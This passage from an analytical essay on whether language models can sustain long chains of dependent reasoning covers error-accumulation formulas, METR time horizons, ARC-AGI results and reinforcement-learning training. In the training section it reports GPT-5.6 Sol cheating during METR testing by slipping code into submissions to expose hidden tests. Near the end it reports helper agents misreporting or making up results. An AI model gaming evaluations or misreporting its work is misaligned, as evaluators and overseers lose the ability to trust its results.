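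The collapse still happens, but the strongest models now reach it on larger puzzles. Utsho and colleagues conclude that current models rely on brittle shortcuts that fail to scale. They expected real algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually, so they took a sharp drop as evidence against it. However, in their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, the chance of solving the puzzle is the accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of moves, so it drops sharply even when the reasoner follows the right algorithm throughout.

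Some of the failures may also have little to do with reasoning. The checking program rejected any answer in the wrong format, and nearly every model failed even the easiest Sudoku, which the prompt presented as a string of 81 characters. GPT-5 Pro got no further than the first Sudoku level but passed all six levels of Boolean satisfiability, a hard logic problem. A general inability to handle many constraints would not produce that pattern.

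### Answers without written steps

Another set of tests comes closer to testing the depth version by removing the written steps. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) ran three small open models on five standard benchmarks, first letting them write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning and then requiring a direct answer, usually within 32 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, on two sets of mathematics problems, sorted by the estimated number of steps each problem needs.

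| Estimated steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, direct answer | 54% | 54% | 18% | 7% |
| School arithmetic, written steps | 98% | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| Competition problems, direct answer | 46% | 31% | 22% | 15% |
| Competition problems, written steps | 88% | 88% | 85% | 83% |

The depth version predicts this pattern, and the figures also show how completely writing out the steps can make up for the limit on problems of this size. Memorised answers don't seem to explain the gap, which was about as large when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the arithmetic problems. However, the depth labels are rough, and the last arithmetic group contains only 14 problems. Writing more tokens also gives a model more computation of every kind, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of extra sequential steps from that of extra computation.

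Kurtulush had also predicted, incorrectly, that writing out steps would hurt performance on problems that need little sequential work. On two sets of mostly factual questions, written reasoning raised accuracy by 0 to 4.6 percentage points. The one clear loss was in programming, where the smallest Qwen model scored 28.7 points lower when it explained its approach before writing code, while the largest scored 23.2 points higher.

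Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested much stronger models this way in late 2025. He made them answer mathematics problems immediately and compared their results with the time people take to solve the same problems. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the problems that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes. This length, called the model's time horizon, had doubled roughly every nine months. *Think Fast* (2026) also estimates time horizons for models that answer without a chain of thought.

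Greenblatt found that meaningless text could help too. Opus 4.5's accuracy on a set of fairly easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51% when it read filler, such as a list of counting numbers, before answering. Repeating the question had a similar effect. The model can use the extra positions to do more work in parallel, but it can't use them to write down a result and build on it.

In January 2026 he published a test that counts dependent steps more directly. A typical question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, without writing the number down. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, compared with about 10% and 4% for GPT-4. On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance.

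A network with dozens of layers could in theory carry out far more than three steps in a single pass, so training evidently leaves most of that depth unused on questions like these. The single-pass limit is real and is easing fairly slowly, but it matters only for reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

### LeCun's formula

For systems that write their reasoning down, the version of the argument about errors matters more. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented its best-known form in talks from 2023. He assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that nothing brings it back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

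This formula gives the earlier figure of 46% for 15 steps at a 5% error rate. The success rate is 37% for 1,000 steps at a 0.1% error rate, and also for 10,000 steps at 0.01%. Under this formula, a procedure can be any length if each step is reliable enough, and per-step reliability has been improving.

It also makes assumptions that often fail. Many wordings lead to the same result, so most tokens in a chain of thought aren't decisive, and n should count only the steps where a mistake would matter. A model can also correct a wrong step. Suppose it errs on 5% of steps, but checks each one, catches 90% of its errors and redoes any step it rejects. If it never rejects a correct step, about 0.5% of the steps it accepts are wrong. A 100-step chain then succeeds 59% of the time, compared with 0.6% without checking.

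This depends on the model being able to recognise its mistakes. Errors in a Sudoku grid are easy to find, but a flawed assumption early in a research project may go unnoticed for months. A model that misunderstands a rule may also approve the same illegal move every time, because its check relies on the same misunderstanding. The formula is therefore more worrying for work with slow or ambiguous feedback than for mathematics or programming.

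The assumption that errors are independent is also weak. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) used about 200,000 prompts to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and reversing lists. They report that a constant, independent error rate fits the results poorly.

In their model, a transformer pays slightly wrong amounts of attention to the items in its context. These inaccuracies add up over a long task, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. When the items are very similar, such as long strings of digits, the inaccuracies tend to push in the same direction, so the total can grow in proportion to the length of the task. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can go. For q = 2 it simplifies to

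accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²)),

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with LeCun's formula, with both set to give 50% at the same length.

| Length of task | Constant, independent errors | Accumulating inaccuracy, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 71% | 94% |
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 16% |
| Four times | 6% | 4% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Raju and Netrapalli propose that noise, rather than a collapse of reasoning, explains why accuracy stays high for a while and then drops sharply, much as in the Apple experiments. Their model fit the data well for most tasks but failed entirely for one, and a version with uncorrelated inaccuracies did about as well overall. The data therefore support a plateau followed by a drop more strongly than they support this particular mechanism.

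Many small chances of error can also add up to a failure that looks like a flaw in the architecture. Ingram and Merritt (2025), in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, trained a very small transformer, with 1.7 million parameters, on grid puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC. On 210 of 302 tasks, it got more than 80% of the individual cells right but fewer than 10% of the complete grids. They attribute this to a mismatch between transformers and the task. But on a grid of 100 cells, even 98% accuracy per cell would produce a perfect grid only 13% of the time if the errors were independent. The result is also weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

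### Small gains per step and large gains in length

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses LeCun's arithmetic to show that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. With accuracy p per step, the longest task a model completes half the time has ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, though models with these accuracies would look almost identical on a short test.

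One experiment tested execution alone by removing the need for planning or knowledge. The model received a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, it got one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones made no mistakes on the first turn. A forecaster who sees scores on short tasks level off could therefore underestimate how much longer the tasks that models can complete are getting.

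However, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, only partly because the context grew longer. Sinha and colleagues edited the history to include a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at a later turn. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made. The model may have continued the pattern of mistakes because it was trained to continue text. LeCun's formula overestimates accuracy here because e rises after the first error.

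Making the models larger did not fix this, but reasoning-focused training largely did. When the Qwen3 models wrote a chain of thought before each answer, their accuracy no longer depended on how many errors the history contained. Among the newest models at the time, GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in a single response and Claude Sonnet 4 about 430. This is some of the best evidence against the error version as a lasting barrier, because the fix was a training change that companies had already made for other reasons. However, the task is extremely simple, and each step has one obviously correct result.

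### A million moves

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning-focused training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle requires 1,048,575 moves, and they completed it without a wrong move.

Their system made a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a simple strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and, on the turns between, make the only legal move that does not involve that disk. The model returned its move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call. No call had to read a long history, so earlier reasoning could not confuse the model.

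The software also chose each move by vote. It kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was unusually long or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong.

If a single answer is wrong 0.2% of the time, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured, the chance of solving a 20-disk puzzle without voting is less than 1 in 10^900, because it takes just over a million correct moves in a row. Now suppose each move is put to a vote until one answer leads by three. If the votes are independent and, in the worst case, all wrong answers agree, a wrong move wins with a probability of about (0.002 / 0.998)³, or 8 in a billion, which gives a 99% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A 30-disk puzzle has about a billion moves, but a lead of four votes would solve it 98% of the time. High reliability therefore takes few extra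 votes per step, as long as most answers to each step are right and the errors don't all fall on the same few positions.

However, the system needed substantial help from outside the model. People had divided the task into single moves and supplied a strategy that works at every stage. Ordinary software tracked the position and counted votes, and the voting worked only because two correct answers to the same step are identical. *LEAD* (2026) uses a similar step-by-step setup, also with the best strategy in the prompt, and focuses on what its title calls a "no-recovery bottleneck". When a call receives only the current position, it lacks the information needed to identify an earlier move as a mistake.

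A company can build this kind of harness for any procedure that someone already knows how to break down, so a high error rate over long chains of steps is a poor reason to expect such work to remain unautomated for long. The method is harder to use in research. Two good proposals for the next experiment are seldom the same, so software can't choose between them by counting votes, and deciding how to divide the problem is often the hardest part.

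## Benchmark gains from reasoning-focused training

The reliability of the voting system that solved the Tower of Hanoi came from outside the model. Since late 2024, the leading companies have also trained the model itself with reinforcement learning that rewards chains of thought when their final answers pass a program's check. The argument for longer timelines depends on the assumption that better training won't remove the limit on iterative reasoning, and this kind of training is the main test of that assumption so far.

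### The training loop

Training starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text. The company also needs a large stock of problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics with known results or programming exercises with hidden tests. In one common recipe, each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several chains of thought for the same problem, say 16. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the chains differ.
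2. A program checks the final answers and gives each chain 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The software compares each chain's score with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so a right chain is 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below.
4. The software adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in the above-average chains become slightly more likely and the tokens in the others slightly less likely.

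When training rewards only the final answer, a model that makes a mistake in line 12 of its reasoning and corrects it in line 30 still earns the full reward. Models pick up habits such as checking a result or dropping an approach that isn't working, because reasoning with those habits reaches the right answer more often. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training raised a base model's score on the AIME mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0% without any worked examples to imitate. The model's reasoning also grew much longer as training went on.

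The trained model can use more tokens on hard problems, either in one long chain of reasoning or in several attempts followed by a vote. A longer chain means more forward passes in sequence, which is the usual way around the fixed depth of a single pass. The model's habit of checking its work matters more for the argument that errors accumulate over long chains, because a corrected error does no harm.

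The training depends on the check in step 2. If all 16 answers are wrong, every chain's score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If the check has a loophole, training rewards the model for using it. This may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often when METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested it in June. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had run with the same harness. In one task, it slipped code into its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

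The results of some work can't be checked, or can be checked only very slowly. A research direction that takes a year to produce results gives one noisy score a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement that METR added in November. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. Two tasks are limited evidence, but this weakness is what one would expect from training that depends on checkable results.

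### Puzzles built to resist memorisation

Chollet's ARC puzzles are a useful check on whether reasoning-focused training does more than help models memorize solutions. The first set remained difficult for AI systems until December 2024, when an early version of OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained this way, scored 75.7%. With about 170 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%.

ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests, released a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The public version of OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it that May. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September 2026.

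ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so blind trial and error scores poorly. The best model scored 0.5% at release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September with the test's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management.

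ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. With OpenAI's context management and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could finish the games.

Chollet said he would change his mind if a model adapted on the fly to something truly new, and these games come closer to that evidence than earlier benchmarks did. They are also relevant to the concept version of the claim, because Astra invented notation while it played. In a game about mechanisms of adjustable length, it planned with lines such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". It wrote the rules of each game in compact logical form and used them to predict what would happen next. These are new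 and useful concepts, though very small, and they don't change the model's weights.

ARC Prize calls the result a step change but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end. Those features also make the games ideal for the training loop, since a company can generate thousands of similar ones and check automatically for wins. A high score on the hidden games would therefore not show whether a model had practised on similar games or could adapt to anything.

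### What the harness contributes

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what the software keeps between moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue from it.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes about them but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games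 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own product, but its explanation is plausible and fits ARC Prize's later figures for Astra.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
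| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the standard harness by 34 points. It also corrects a comparison that many reports made, including TNW's own, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

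So the harness supplies part of the iteration by carrying the result of each step to the next. But the model worked out everything the harness carries, and nobody gave it a strategy, whereas people supplied one for the Tower of Hanoi. A person who forgot all their thinking between moves, except for a few notes, would also play badly, and nobody would attribute that to poor reasoning.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers object to a score that relies on proprietary software rival developers can't use. That is a good reason to compare companies by the standard harness. It matters less for a timeline, which concerns what a complete system can do, and other companies can probably build equivalent software. Strands Agents says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the open-source harness it makes, compared with 30.16% officially, but this is a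 vendor's claim about its own product.

It is less clear how well this kind of memory would work on longer tasks. A summary of one puzzle game can hold nearly everything that matters, but a summary of months of research may leave out a detail that later turns out to be important. ARC-AGI-3 can't show how often that would happen.

### Time horizons and their error bars

Games say little about work, so forecasters rely more on METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR pays skilled people to do most of them so that it knows how long they take. It then fits a curve for each model:

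p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and the model is usually several times faster than that on tasks it completes.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's tasks require an agent to do one thing, see what happens and decide what to do next. METR also excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. If models could not sustain dependent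 steps at all, that failure should have appeared on these tasks.

The recent values are very uncertain, though, because METR has few long tasks. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the model's first estimate, about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of those take at least eight hours, up from 14. None takes longer than about 30 hours, and METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Paying one person to complete one 160-hour task would cost $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and METR would have to find a programmer with a month free.

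In March METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep curves and so made every curve a little too shallow. This raised the 50% horizon for strong models, and removing the penalty lowered recent values by as much as 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is now 11 hours 59 minutes. It falls to 7 hours 11 minutes on only the tasks METR has kept private, mainly because Opus 4.6 did so well on a few public machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR saw no sign that the model had memorised the answers.

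Even precise horizons would be hard to extrapolate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, so the chart probably exaggerates progress in those years. Gains since then have been in the range where difficulty rises steadily, and Fithian's result gives no reason to discount them.

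METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR's newest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, while models are weaker at judgement than at coding.

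### A constant rate of failure

The shape of these curves says something about why models fail. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple account in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that a task consists of many parts, that failing any part ruins the whole, and that the risk of failure is the same for every minute of the task, measured in human time. The chance of success then decays like a radioactive sample:

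p(t) = 2^(−t/H)

H is the half-life, which is also the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon, where p is 0.8, is t = H × log(0.8) / log(0.5), or about 0.32 H. The 99% horizon is about 0.0145 H, so a model with a 12-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. This is LeCun's formula with minutes instead of tokens, and it implies that models will reach very high reliability much later than 50% reliability.

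Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. METR's original figures for o3 and GPT-5 are in the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for Opus 4.5 are in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
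| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Constant failure rate | any | | 0.32 |

With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. At 27 minutes it was barely ahead of GPT-5, although its 50% horizon was twice as long. (The interval for that 50% horizon reached beyond 20 hours, which METR put down to limited data.)

Part of the reason is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard for a model. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on fewer than 2% of them.

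A mixture like this flattens the curve even if Ord is right about each kind of task. Suppose a model has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 40 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon would be 2 hours 20 minutes and its 80% horizon 22 minutes, a ratio of 0.16. The half-lives are invented, but the resulting figures are close to GPT-5's actual ones.

The fitting method also contributes. METR's formula assigns very short tasks almost no chance of failure, but models do fail a few of them, and the formula can fit those failures only with a shallower curve. For Opus 4.5, the ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a β of about 0.58, and that curve predicts failure on 5% of two-minute tasks. Ord's formula with the same 50% horizon predicts 0.5%.

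METR tested how much failures on short tasks affect its estimates by recalculating them as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. This change alone raised the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from about 0.10 to more than 0.22.

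Noise in the human times is another source of distortion. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its testers fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When it tried to remove the effect of this noise, the horizons for Opus 4.6 were 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. METR warns against relying on these numbers because the method extrapolates to a noise level nobody has observed.

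So the true gap is probably smaller than 0.09 suggests, but it still looks larger than a constant failure rate would produce. This counts against the error version of the claim. Models complete some long tasks every time and always fail others that take people no longer. If accumulated small mistakes were the main problem, length would predict failure well and success would fall steeply past the horizon. The consistent failures look more like missing skills than bad luck over many steps. Running the model again won't fix them, though training on similar tasks might.

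This evidence gives less support to the expectation that models will soon take over whole jobs. For an employer who needs work to be right four times in five, the relevant measure is the 80% horizon, which was still under half an hour for Opus 4.5. However, METR notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates over the longer run.

### Faster progress since 2024

Time horizons come mostly from software work. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more subjects because it combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce the published scores. A model's expected score rises from 0 to 100% along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how steep the curve is. Old and new models can be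 compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models' scores link those benchmarks. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. Reasoning-focused training is an obvious possible cause, but the dates match only roughly. OpenAI released its first model of this kind in September 2024, five months after the estimated change.

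Since then the rate has roughly held. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) quotes Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. The two numbers cover different periods and data, so the difference between them is not good evidence of further acceleration.

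Progress at Anthropic may have sped up more. METR spent about eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

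METR cautioned that Anthropic's index may overstate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify. The same concern applies to Epoch's index. Most benchmarks use questions that a program can mark, because these are cheap to run, and reasoning-focused training also works best on such questions. The indices are good evidence that no architectural limit has stopped progress on these questions, but they can't show whether skills they have little data on improved at the same pace.

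### Better training or a bigger bill

Ord also questions these gains because they may depend on extra computation that users pay for with every answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he compared an ordinary model with a successor that had reasoning-focused training, and tested the successor with and without a long chain of thought. The training alone improved results somewhat on sets of mathematics and science questions, but most of the improvement appeared only when the successor wrote a long chain of thought.

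If he is right, the trend could slow for a reason unrelated to architecture. A company pays for training once, but for a longer chain of reasoning every time someone asks a question. Each further gain seems to need a multiple of the tokens, and at some point it is cheaper to have a person do the work. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as reasoning time increases. Spending is rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, at list prices, in October 2026, up 62% in a month.

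Anders Cairns Woodruff disputes the conclusion. Longer tasks cost more whoever does them, so the cost per task should rise as models take on longer ones. It is more useful to compare that cost with what a person would be paid to do the same work, and he argues that by this measure capability gains have not come from AI becoming less affordable.

Ord's division of the credit between training and longer chains of reasoning is also debatable, because the longer chains are useful only with the training. If a base model were allowed to write 50,000 tokens, most of them would not improve its answer.

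Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 don't clearly support either side. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort, far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, so longer reasoning before each move can't explain the whole difference between the two models. But that run was also Astra's most expensive. The maximum-effort run scored highest and cost about half as much, because a model that reasons before it moves wastes fewer moves. People are still much cheaper, at about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

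The dispute matters for extrapolating trends, but it gives little support to the claim about iterative reasoning, because a model that needs an expensive chain of 50,000 tokens to solve a problem is still performing a long series of dependent steps.

### New ability or old ability drawn out

The other dispute is more directly about what models can learn. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after training with checkable rewards, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when k was large. The base models could already produce the reasoning chains that the trained models wrote, but did so less often.

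For example, suppose the base model solves one problem on 5% of attempts and another on 2%, and training raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 3.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

Step 4 of the training loop makes this likely, because the software can only reinforce chains that the model has already produced, and it reinforces the common successful ones most often. Yue and colleagues found that six popular training algorithms performed similarly. Distillation, in which one model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did add new patterns. Chollet's description of a system that fetches stored programs fits these results fairly well.

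*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) opposes, in its title, the view that reinforcement learning cannot do this. A curriculum orders problems so that the model meets harder ones as it improves. If the base model solves a problem once in ten million attempts, 16 reasoning chains will almost never include a right answer for training to reinforce. In principle, practice on easier problems could raise the success rate to one in ten, and 16 chains would then probably include at least one right answer.

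The comparison with the base model also becomes less meaningful as tasks get longer. If training raises the reliability of each step from 90% to 99%, the chance of completing a 200-step task rises from about one in 1.4 billion to 13%. The base model could already produce a successful chain, but only in the sense that it gives every possible text some tiny probability. Sampling would not find that chain in practice, and even with 256 attempts, someone has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. For a forecast based on the work AI can do, an improvement this large counts as a new ability.

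The finding does give some support to the concept version. Yue and colleagues report that the range of problems a model can solve at all often narrows as training continues. That is an acceptable tradeoff in mathematics contests, where the standard approaches usually work. But original research sometimes depends on an idea that a model would try only once in a thousand attempts, and training that makes the usual approaches more reliable may make that idea even rarer.

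## Performance in real research

Benchmark tasks come with a fixed goal and a way to tell whether the agent has reached it. Researchers often have to decide what would count as an answer, and they may work for months before they learn that an idea was bad. If models fail at such work because they cannot sustain a chain of steps that depend on one another, the argument for longer timelines still holds despite the benchmark gains. But missing background knowledge, slow feedback, poor judgement or a lack of lasting memory could cause the same failures, and companies might fix some of these problems without a new architecture.

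### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called a shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

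They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting shifts in the data given to a model for tables. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper and $3,000 for its own tokens, along with GPU time and full web access. It could start other agents to help and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

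The agent did all the engineering. It surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments, though nine of eleven colleagues polled beforehand had expected it to get stuck in a loop of errors. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. But the original authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

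In the personas run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other run, it tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, after small experiments on data with artificial shifts. It used the remaining time, about 110 hours, to argue that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

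Accumulated mistakes don't explain this well. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent misreported or made up a result, and the main agent caught every one. When a replication seemed to overturn the main finding about tables, the agent rechecked the statistics and found the error. It corrected individual steps but never reconsidered the direction of the project.

The agent also had feedback from its own AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Part of the trouble was that the reviewer listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight.

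Lost context may have contributed. As the days passed, the agents stopped following rules they had acknowledged at the start, such as the page limit, and Kirgis and colleagues blame the repeated condensing of the agents' context. But the harness bug also forced the agent to restart with only a short summary and its files, and although this happened 14 times in one run and five times in the other, the two papers were about equally poor. This suggests that lost context was not the main problem, though two runs on different questions can't establish that.

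The concept version of the claim fits these failures best. Kirgis and colleagues found the agent's opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Those are the ideas one is most likely to get from the existing literature. When these hypotheses failed, the agent needed new ones based on what it had just learned, but it produced only narrower versions of the old ones. The researchers disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity, a failure of logic or a tendency to commit to an idea too early.

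The researchers repeated the table experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Claude had left more than half of its token budget unspent, but GPT-5.6 Sol used the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money switching between hypotheses and had little left when it began to test one at scale. It improved on Claude's attempt by finding a dataset with a real shift, but it also made no new contribution.

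Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and they may have favoured their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had failed. Nobody knows how a human researcher would have scored after six days on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

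Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 12-hour time horizon can do 12 hours of original research. It is less informative about how long the weakness will last. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, a company could use their verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning. But both papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether these reviewers would have accepted a good one.

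### Clear feedback and few ideas

METR has tested agents on research with immediate feedback. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR estimates that each 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour.

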